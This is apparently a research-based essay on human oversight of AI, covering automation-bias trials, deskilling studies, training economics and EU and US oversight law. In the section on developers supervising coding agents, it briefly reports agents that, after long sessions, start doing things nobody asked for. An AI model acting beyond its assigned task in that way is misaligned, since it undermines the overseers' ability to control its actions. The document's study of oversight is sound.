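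To separate experience from the difficulty of the task, the researchers gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. More students than doctors were "deferential", meaning they gave right answers only when the AI was right. The difference was about 7 percentage points after adjustment for other factors. But this measure can't distinguish people who follow the AI from people who don't know the answer. A doctor who ignored the AI and had an 11.5 percent chance of being right on each case where the AI was wrong would get two or three such cases all wrong about three times in four, and would count as deferential. The comparison therefore favours experience only slightly, and it doesn't really test outsiders, since medical students have some training.

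Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* gives Xu's explanation of the results, which is that an expert can compare the AI's reasoning with what she already knows, while a less experienced user may treat the explanation itself as evidence. If this is right, an expert is safest when she forms an opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment gave this some support, since among doctors who saw written explanations, the deferential share was 19 points higher when the AI's answer came before their own.

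Other trials found that doctors were easier to mislead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025 they diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

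Those doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for doctors whose recommendations had no inserted errors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the other group. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, first-choice accuracy on those cases was about 29 points lower, twice the difference across all six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of the doctors probably avoided the errors because they never read them.

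*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial from 2026, tested a way to help doctors notice such errors. It gave 72 doctors six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors inserted into three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. A safety officer could read the same traffic light, but the trial doesn't show whether it would help them, because it included only doctors, who could investigate a red light themselves.

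In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received a misleading response from a language model about a rare blood disease often kept their original answer or changed to a worse one. Seeing the model's reasoning didn't help. The estimates are extremely imprecise, but they suggest that a medical qualification gives less protection against misleading responses about diseases that doctors rarely see.

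People can't easily tell whether AI advice has helped them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* tested 185 medical students who hadn't yet started their hospital placements. With AI, 65 of them became more accurate and 26 less accurate, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. An overseer may therefore sincerely but wrongly believe that they follow the AI only when it's right.

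All these trials asked people to make a diagnosis with advice at hand, which is harder than overseeing. An overseer can refer a doubtful report to someone else, so the trials may underestimate how many errors people could flag. On the other hand, the researchers who inserted errors put them in half the cases, and people are worse at spotting rare errors.

### When patients and doctors judge the same answers

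Experts and laypeople judge AI answers to medical questions differently. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave 300 people without medical expertise answers to medical questions. A doctor on an online health platform had written some of the answers, and a language model had written the rest. Physicians had already rated the model's answers as high or low in accuracy.

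The participants couldn't effectively tell the AI's answers from the doctors', and they considered the AI's answers just as valid even when their accuracy was low. A company that relied on the participants' approval to check answers would therefore pass many that physicians would reject.

Lay people can still contribute here. Patients are good judges of whether an answer is clear and addresses their worries, much as Aristotle's guest is a good judge of the feast. But a company makes a mistake if it treats their satisfaction as evidence that the medical advice is correct. The participants were also giving their opinion of each answer, with no training in finding errors and no reference to check against. An outside supervisor with both might do considerably better, though the comparison with untrained readers can't show by how much.

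### Developers who oversee coding agents

Software developers are practitioners whose job now includes overseeing AI. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise AI agents that write code. Thirteen had at least seven years' programming experience. Twelve worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, so some of the habits they described may be particular to that company.

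The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote any code. They gave it standing instructions, listed files it must never delete, and worked out a plan with it. They also divided the work into small pieces they could test separately. One developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent to itself, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and make a different one.

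After the agent had finished, the developers compared the new code with the old, ran tests or asked another AI model to review it. How closely they checked it depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues would rely on the developer to know exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration.

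They mostly didn't watch the agent while it worked. Most never looked at its reasoning, and the few who did only glanced at it. This may have been sensible for such small tasks. They noticed some problems indirectly, for example when the agent took unusually long.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers took four shortcuts when reviewing finished work. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so they checked the plan instead of the code. They took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right. They skimmed summaries and file names, expecting any serious problem to stand out. They also trusted the agent when they knew little about the subject.

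Developers' trust in the agent on unfamiliar ground matters most for deciding who can oversee it. A developer who didn't know a particular software library said they "usually will have to trust the model". Another had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. This developer had read every line and thought it all "looked legit", but admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go". On that feature, an experienced programmer was close to being an outside supervisor, and reading every line didn't make up for not knowing how to recognize bad Go code.

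The developers found an agent's code harder to review than their own, even in familiar languages. One had only a "very surface level" understanding of it and needed quite some time even to change a font size. They also had to recheck everything after each correction, since the agent might have altered something else.

Dhanorkar and colleagues asked people what they did, without testing them on faulty code, so the interviews can't show how many errors any of this caught. The developers who skimmed may have missed few errors, or many without realizing it.

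### What gives an error away

An overseer can catch an error only if something available to them reveals it, such as a written rule. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses an AI system that helps an employer decide whom to interview. The system's provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If the system selects 30 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men, the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, which breaks the rule. An overseer who has never hired anyone can catch this error by dividing 30 by 40.

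A recruiter who reads one application at a time will probably not notice that an AI system is rejecting women unfairly, because each rejection may look reasonable. The unfairness shows only in the totals, and these must be large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. If the system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, one more invitation to a woman would make the rates equal. The same rates among 1,000 women and 1,000 men would mean 300 and 400 invitations, a difference very hard to attribute to chance. Someone must then judge whether the difference is unfair or has a legitimate explanation, which requires knowledge of the jobs as well as the numbers.

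Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who correct individual outputs, people who look for problems in the system over days or weeks, and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. Practical experience seems to matter most for correcting individual outputs. But clinicians do badly at finding a system's bias from individual outputs. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, clinicians failed to catch a biased model's bad advice even when they saw an explanation of its logic.

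Omissions are harder for everyone to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. An outsider can notice that a report lacks a section if a checklist calls for it, but to notice that the report fails to mention an aneurysm, someone has to search the scan. Kim's very experienced readers were much better at this than the beginners when they worked alone, but people who can do it won't necessarily do it. Many of the readers trusted that the manufacturer had tuned the software to find everything, and worried little about what it might have missed.

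Advice can also follow the textbook and still be wrong for the patient. The vessels that Kim's software wrongly marked as aneurysms were mostly harmless loops and widenings that resemble one, and the very experienced readers weren't swayed by these errors. Xu and colleagues noticed that their AI did poorly with atypical symptoms and unexpected features in a photograph, while people had more trouble when the signs of disease were subtle. Some lay participants also did better than the AI on atypical images, so judging an unusual case correctly doesn't always require a practitioner.

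Sometimes the output is correct but isn't what the user wanted. One of Dhanorkar's developers imagined asking for a program that plans a journey from X to Y with a break at T. The agent might only add T to the route, when the user also wanted to be able to set the length of the break. A person who knows what the program is for could notice this without knowing how to write one.

Finally, AI systems make errors that no competent person would. One developer's agent referred to parts of a program that didn't exist. Another developer found that after half an hour or an hour of work, an agent would start doing things nobody had asked for. Programming experience alone wouldn't have taught them to expect such errors, but an outsider who had spent months with the same agent might expect them too.

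In the last column of the table, "yes" means that the row is based on inference, and "partly" means that there is evidence about practitioners or beginners but none about outside supervisors.

| Kind of error | Who can catch it | Evidence | Inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken explicit rule | Anyone with the rule and the facts | Hiring example in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* | Yes |
| False citation | Anyone can look up whether the source exists; a practitioner may have to judge whether it supports the claim | No direct test | Yes |
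| Pattern across many cases | An outside supervisor with good totals; practitioners often miss it in single cases | Clinicians missed a biased model's bad advice (University of Michigan) | Partly |
| Missing item | A practitioner who searches for herself; an outsider if a checklist names the item | Without AI, very experienced readers found 94% of aneurysms and beginners 69% (Kim and colleagues) | Partly |
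| Advice that fits the rules but not this case | Usually a practitioner | False marks swayed beginners but not very experienced readers (Kim and colleagues) | Partly |
| Right answer to the wrong question | Whoever knows what the work is for | A developer's example (Dhanorkar and colleagues) | Yes |
| Error no person would make | Someone who knows the system's habits; anyone, if it is glaring | Developers' accounts (Dhanorkar and colleagues) | Yes |

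A single catch rate doesn't show which kinds of errors each overseer catches. Suppose the hospital's system produces 50 wrong reports, of which 40 misread the scan and 10 leave out a density figure required by the hospital's rules. The radiologist catches 60 percent of each kind. The safety officer, who has a checklist, catches every missing figure and none of the misreadings. Overall, she catches 60 percent of the wrong reports and he catches 20 percent.

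Now suppose an update makes the system better at reading scans but more likely to leave out figures, so that 10 reports contain a misread scan and 40 omit a figure. Her catch rate is still 60 percent, but his rises to 80 percent, although he has learned nothing. Together they would have caught 34 of the 50 errors before the update and 46 after it. The hospital would have to count each kind of error separately to see that the officer still can't catch misread scans.

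## Whether overseers keep, or ever gain, the skill they need

The radiologist catches misread scans because she can read scans herself. If she spends all day checking the AI system's reports instead, she may lose that ability, which researchers call deskilling. Her successor, who has only ever checked reports, may never gain it, which some call "never-skilling". Either problem could occur without the other, so each needs separate evidence.

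Most studies of either question measure how well people do the task after someone has switched the AI off. That tests whether an overseer could take over. Noticing the AI's mistakes is a different ability, and few studies measure it.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

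Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors, with an average of 28 years' experience, at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The main analysis compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

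The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. At the earlier rate they would have found them in about 184 of the 648, so about 39 patients may have gone home with a growth that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was about 6 per 100 colonoscopies in both periods.

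In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, however, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, nearly doubled over the same period, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits.

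Budzyń and colleagues had reported the jump in numbers themselves. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from the waiting list. The fall in the detection rate remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't check whether the doctors had rushed. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which can happen when a few unusually good months are followed by ordinary ones.

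The figures for individual doctors are mostly noise. One physician told The Hospitalist that his rate might vary by 8 percent or more by chance in such a small dataset. That sounds right, since with about 40 colonoscopies per doctor in each period, a typical chance swing is about 7 percentage points. Combining the results of 19 doctors evens out most of this variation, and the probability that chance alone would produce an overall fall of at least 6 points is below 1%.

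In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and focus on something else, such as viewing the whole bowel lining. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or misleading. But the patients in this comparison had their colonoscopies without AI, so reallocation would explain the fall without making it harmless.

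In a reply printed with the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, three of the Polish study's researchers wrote that they had designed it to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter, and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

If the doctors had only got used to waiting for the marks on the screen, they should recover once the AI is gone. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this at three Norwegian clinics in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies before getting the AI, 100 with it and 100 after losing it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before the AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent afterwards.

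So there was no sign of a lasting loss, but with only six experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall to about 23 percent to a rise to about 31 percent. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect wears off. This would reassure a hospital planning to give up its AI system, but it is less reassuring for one that uses AI every day and then has an outage, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones.

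But Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline even among doctors who were still using AI. They followed a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, the doctors' detection rate in the rooms without AI did not fall, and doctors who had started with high rates improved.

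*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, welcomes the result but notes some limitations. The study took place at one centre, none of the doctors were beginners, and the research team included developers of the AI system. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* rates the Polish result as an early signal rather than an established effect. That seems right. Experienced doctors may well do worse for a while on days without AI, but nobody has shown that they forget how to find adenomas.

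None of these studies tested how often doctors noticed a growth that the AI had failed to mark. The closest measure is the Polish doctors' detection rate with the AI on, which was 25.3 percent, no better than the 28.4 percent they achieved before they had the AI. If they had kept looking as carefully as before, the AI's marks should have raised the rate. They may have been overseeing the AI badly, but the heavier workload and the different patients could also explain the rate.

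### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots have supervised automation for much longer than doctors have. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and took away their automated systems in stages. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand. Only two of the 16 ever practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. But when the pilots had to fly that way, they mostly kept to the assigned course, height and speed. On arrival, for instance, they strayed from 10 percent of the assigned altitudes, compared with 2 percent on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance.

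The thinking skills needed for flying had held up much less well. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, only one pilot got through the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant mistake. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to give up the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. The pilots could still operate the old navigation equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

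Those tests measured the ability to take over, but Casner and colleagues also ran one closer to overseeing. They secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made some instruments give false readings. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading failed, 15 of the 16 flew on until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off four times or more.

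The pilots almost always noticed the problem but often failed to work out what was true. The skills these pilots had kept could be enough for an overseer who only has to flag a doubtful result and pass it on, but not for one who has to deal with the problem alone.

During other parts of the session, an experimenter asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and mind wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues infer that pilots may keep these skills if they closely follow what the automation is doing, and may lose them if they turn it on and stop paying attention. If that is right, overseeing a system attentively preserves some of the skill needed to oversee it.

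However, people who are easily distracted may always have made more mistakes. The pilots had also never taken the test before, so the results can't show that they had once done better. Better evidence of forgetting comes from a 1971 experiment that trained pilots and retested them after four months without flying. They could still control the aircraft well, but they had become worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of where they were. But those pilots had stopped flying altogether, unlike pilots who watch an autopilot every day.

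### Newcomers who learn with AI

All these people had learned their job before automation arrived or had thorough training in doing it without automation. Bainbridge expected trouble with later generations, who would never have learned those skills.

The Norwegian trial also included seven less experienced doctors. With the AI on, they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 39.5 percent of patients, up from 31.9 percent before. When they worked without it again, the figure was 36.3 percent, but this was hardly higher than the original rate once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between the doctors. The AI helped them find more polyps, but there was no clear evidence that they learned to find more without it. But three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest gain or loss in skill.

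Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 software developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small features with it. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The developers who had used AI scored 50 percent on average, and the others scored 67 percent. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

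Shen and Tamkin designed the quiz around the skills a person needs to check AI-written code. It tested finding and diagnosing errors, understanding concepts, and reading code but not writing it. The quiz is therefore better evidence about overseeing than the colonoscopy studies, although nobody had to catch a mistake in an AI system's actual work.

The gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Both groups had read plenty of Trio code during the task, but the typical developer without AI had run into three errors and had to fix them, while the typical developer with AI ran into one. If this explains the gap, newcomers who spend their days reviewing AI-written code might learn to read it fluently and still struggle to tell why it fails.

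Anthropic, where Tamkin works, divides the AI users into six groups according to how they used the assistant.

| How they worked | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, ended by having the AI write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on the AI to check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
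| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| No AI | 26 | 25 | 67% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 33 percent. The 12 in the other three averaged about 69 percent, much the same as the people without AI. The two people who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions scored highest, and what they did was very like overseeing. This is weak evidence, because there were only two of them and the developers chose how to use the assistant. The more curious or able developers may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway.

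The session took about an hour, and the quiz came straight after the task, so the trial can't show what anyone would remember a month later or learn in a year on the job. The assistant was GPT-4o in a chat window, which is very different from today's coding agents. Shen and Tamkin think that agents could reduce learning even more, because people don't have to think as hard about what to ask. Anthropic describes the developers as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were experienced programmers learning one new tool, so someone who has never learned to program might be affected quite differently.

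In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software developer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task if they hand it to an AI, but replies that they may finish more tasks. Someone who learns only 75 percent as much from each task would keep up by finishing a third more of them. The AI group in the trial was nowhere near that much faster, but Goedecke points out that many of them retyped the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it, and that the rest were about 25 percent faster than the people without AI. But doing more tasks would make up for the loss only if each one taught something new. A developer who always hands the debugging to an AI won't learn to debug by finishing more tasks.

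### Later tests, and AI that teaches

Several experiments have tested what people can do after working with AI, and the results don't all agree. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students programmed with AI and 26 without. The students without AI did better on a quiz about the material, both immediately and at a later test. At the later test, 41 percent of the AI group couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4 percent of the others. It's hard to check a program you barely remember submitting, though recalling code is a different skill from telling good code from bad.

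*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles. Those who had asked for AI help in one round solved fewer items per minute in the next, when no help was available, than those who hadn't (3.42 against 3.86). People who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask, which could account for some of the gap. People's results with AI also overstated how well they then did alone, which is the more useful finding for employers.

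Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, makes a similar point with data on 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Two programmers can hand in equally good AI-assisted work even if one has used AI to practise more effectively and the other to avoid practising. A hospital that judged its trainees by the reports they signed off would have the same difficulty telling who had used AI to practise and who had used it to avoid practising.

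Other experiments are less alarming. In 2023, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* reported that beginners who had trained with an AI code generator did about as well without it as beginners who had never had one. A week later, the AI-trained group did slightly better, though that could have been chance. The result is evidence that learning with AI need not lead to never-skilling, although beginners who already knew more about programming may have gained more from the AI.

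*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares two more recent sets of results that show opposite effects. In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained after a week. In a set of trials with 1,222 people, AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 34th percentile.

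How people used the AI may explain much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes found that the gains went mainly to people who asked the assistant to explain things, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. In the larger set of trials, the harm fell mainly on people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Shen and Tamkin's developers showed the same pattern. In all three cases people chose how to use the AI, so nobody yet knows whether telling trainees to ask for explanations would help those who would rather have the answer.

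These experiments mostly measured knowledge of the material or the ability to do the task alone. None followed people long enough to see whether those who had only ever overseen an AI system eventually became good at overseeing it.

### Who pays to train the next experts

Newcomers also need somebody to hire them. The routine work that junior staff do has traditionally covered part of the cost of training them, and AI is now good at a lot of that work.

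Suppose a software company pays a junior developer $50,000 a year. Each year she does routine work worth $60,000, and senior developers spend $20,000 worth of their time teaching her, so the company loses $20,000 on her over two years. Then she becomes an expert whose work is worth $120,000 a year. The company pays her $105,000, and she stays two more years before a rival hires her. The company earns back $30,000 and comes out $10,000 ahead, so training her makes sense.

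If an AI system could do the same routine work for $30,000, her work would be worth no more than that to the company. It would lose $40,000 a year while she trained, $80,000 in all, and still earn back only $30,000. To break even, it would have to halve her pay to $25,000, which few people could live on. Each company would prefer to hire experts trained elsewhere, but if none trained its own, there would soon be too few to hire.

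This depends on AI raising the value of experts less than it lowers the value of juniors. If the trained developer, working with AI, were worth $40,000 a year more than her pay instead of $15,000, the company would break even again. Companies that badly need people who can oversee AI might therefore keep training them. AI tutors could also save senior developers some time.

Counting junior jobs may not reveal the problem, however. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, presents an economic model in which automating entry-level work can do harm even if just as many newcomers have jobs. It works roughly like this:

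1. Newcomers pick up tacit knowledge by working alongside experts, and later pass it on to newcomers of their own.
2. The best experts run teams and teach several newcomers at once, which spreads the best methods.
3. Better automation of entry-level work raises output as soon as firms adopt it.
4. It may also move newcomers away from the best experts.
5. The next generation of experts then knows less than it would have, and so has less to teach.

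Suppose the best expert in a field knows ten useful methods and an ordinary expert knows six. Before automation, four newcomers work for the best expert and learn all ten. After automation, she needs only two newcomers, so the other two work for ordinary experts and learn six. All four still have work, and output has gone up, but they learn eight methods on average instead of ten.

A contract can't easily prevent this, because nobody can verify whether an expert has passed on what she knows. In the model, automation can also have the opposite effect. If it lets the best experts take on more newcomers, good methods spread faster than before.

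Ide's argument is theoretical and concerns growth and welfare in general, not AI oversight. It also relies on newcomers learning from the experts they work with. AI explanations might replace some of that teaching, as the gains in Contractor and Reyes's experiment suggest. But an AI system trained mainly on human writing may be unable to pass on tacit knowledge.

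## Laws, roles and training for overseers

If companies stop training new experts, a law requiring every overseer to be an expert would become hard to obey. Most current and planned rules don't require this, and each fits a different view of who can oversee an AI system.

### What the law requires of an overseer

The EU AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, and the organisation to support them. The European Commission's *Article 26* states this rule in a single sentence, which doesn't mention experience of the task. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the amendments of July 2026 left the sentence unchanged.

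The European Commission's *Article 14* is more specific. It requires the company that supplies the system to make it possible for overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, overrule it and stop the system. A person could do most of this without being able to do the system's job, so Article 14 comes closest to the view that overseeing AI is a skill of its own. But a regulator could decide that correctly interpreting a flagged brain scan requires being able to read brain scans.

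*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Article 14 for ignoring that more accurate systems are harder to supervise, because people trust them more and so notice fewer of their failures. The adopted text does name automation bias, but it only requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Awareness may not help much, judging by the Berlin students who received only a warning.

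None of these duties applies yet. The amending law postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include AI used in hiring, education and credit decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. A tool that reads scans would normally be a medical device, so the hospital probably has until the later date.

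The Act has a separate duty on AI literacy, but the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu doesn't require an employer to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer could apparently comply by running a suitable course, even if one of its overseers learned little from it.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), European data protection authorities said that a company cannot avoid this restriction by having an employee approve whatever the machine decides. Under the guidelines, as quoted in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), a person's involvement counts only if that person has the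 "authority and competence to change the decision" and considers all the relevant data. The UK regulator, the ICO, quotes a similar requirement for anyone who reviews a fully automated decision after the person affected has challenged it.

This guidance is closer to the practitioner view than the AI Act is, because someone who can competently change a loan refusal presumably knows how to decide on loans. It does not specify how much experience is enough. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful.

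California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is stricter. It bars health insurers' AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional who is competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the patient's history and what the patient's own doctor recommended. Even this law is less demanding than the strictest practitioner view, because a cardiologist who has never operated may be competent to evaluate a request for heart surgery.

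Rule 5.3 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which US states adapt for their own use, covers lawyers who supervise people without a law licence. The lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that an assistant's conduct is compatible with her own professional duties. She is responsible for misconduct that she ordered or approved, or that she knew about in time to limit the harm but did nothing to address. She doesn't need to have done the assistant's job, so a lawyer who has never traced a witness can supervise an investigator who does. But she has to know the standard the work must meet, and she risks losing her licence. In 2024 the association drew on the same rule in its advice on generative AI.

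If the hospital's safety officer had no clinical licence, whether he could oversee the system that reads head scans would depend on which of these models the hospital had to follow.

| Model | Could the safety officer oversee the system? |
|---|---|
| AI Act | Yes, for duties he is competent to do, such as monitoring alert rates |
| GDPR guidance | Not as the person who reviews a diagnosis, since he couldn't competently change one |
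| SB 1120 | Not for decisions about a patient's care |
| Lawyers' Rule 5.3 | No, but a doctor who had never read scans perhaps could |

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that these two EU laws fall short on the quality of oversight and on how overseers fit into an organisation. The hospital would therefore have to write most of the job descriptions itself.

### Dividing the work into three layers

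Gaube and colleagues sort kinds of overseer into at least three layers. People in the real-time layer correct single outputs, and those in the compliance layer enforce laws and contracts. People in the systemic layer, which is between these two, look for patterns across many cases and can change the system, the training or the workflow.

For head scans, Gaube and colleagues assign the real-time layer to the radiologists who write the reports. They assign the systemic layer to senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers, and the compliance layer to compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies. A hospital could divide the duties further, based on what each one requires.

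| Duty | Layer | Who | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the finding on one patient | Real-time | Practitioner (radiologist on duty) | She has to know what the scan shows |
| Read scans when the system is down | Real-time | Practitioner (radiologist on duty) | Takeover requires the current ability to read scans unaided |
| Check that every scan reached the system | Real-time | Outside supervisor (department clerk) | The clerk only has to compare two counts |
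| Monitor alert rates, delays and overrides | Systemic | Oversight expert (safety officer, after training) | He has to know how the system fails and how much figures vary by chance |
| Re-read a sample of scans for missed bleeds | Systemic | Practitioner (a radiologist who didn't write the first report) | Nobody else can find a bleed that the system missed |
| Suspend the system for one scanner or group of patients | Systemic | Practitioner and oversight expert together | She can judge the harm to patients, and he knows how widespread the problem is |
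| Check that staff use the system only for its approved purpose | Compliance | Outside supervisor (compliance officer) | The officer compares records with a written rule |
| Judge whether a missed bleed harmed a patient | Compliance | Practitioner, who advises the compliance officer | This is a medical question |

The clerk's seemingly trivial job guards against a dangerous failure. Gaube and colleagues point out that scans sometimes never reach the AI server. If the scanners produced 120 scans on Monday and the system analysed 117, three patients have no alert because their scans were never analysed. A busy doctor may take the missing alert to mean that no bleed was found.

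Overseers in different layers also have to pass problems to each other. Suppose the system normally flags 10 scans in 100, but flags 16 in 100 in the week after an update. The safety officer finds that nearly all the extra alerts come from one scanner. He can't tell whether they are mistakes, so he asks a radiologist to re-read 40 of them, and 30 show only calcium. She and the officer suspend the system for that scanner, and the radiologists read its scans unaided. The compliance officer then asks the manufacturer what the update changed.

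Missed bleeds are much harder to monitor. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients have a bleed, and the system misses 4 of them and raises no false alarms, leaving about 900 scans unflagged. A radiologist who re-read 200 of these at random would find about one missed bleed on average. If the system missed twice as many, she would find about two, and the hospital couldn't distinguish that from bad luck.

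The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also warns that a sample must cover different groups of people, because the system may do worse for some, and that reviewers may find an error only after it has done harm.

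A hospital should allow for real-time overseers who aren't professionals. Gaube and colleagues also apply their framework to insulin pumps that adjust the dose automatically, where the real-time overseer is the patient or sometimes a parent with no medical education. The parent can compare the pump's reading with the child's symptoms, such as shakiness or sweating, and do a finger-prick test if they don't match. The test lets the parent check the reading independently, much as multiplication lets someone check proposed factors of RSA-896. But if the pump fails, the parent may have to work out a dose by hand, and doing the test doesn't prepare them for that.

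Experienced practitioners can also handle the systemic layer of oversight, which is not always left to people who watch dashboards. In Gaube and colleagues' example of air traffic control, experienced controllers continually test the AI and look for errors that colleagues in several sectors have noticed. Engineers then translate the controllers' complaints into technical terms.

### Authority, time and motive

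A well-chosen overseer can still fail if the employer makes the job impossible. EDPS lists things that organisations wrongly assume about overseers, including that they know what to do, can do it, have the authority to decide and want the right outcome.

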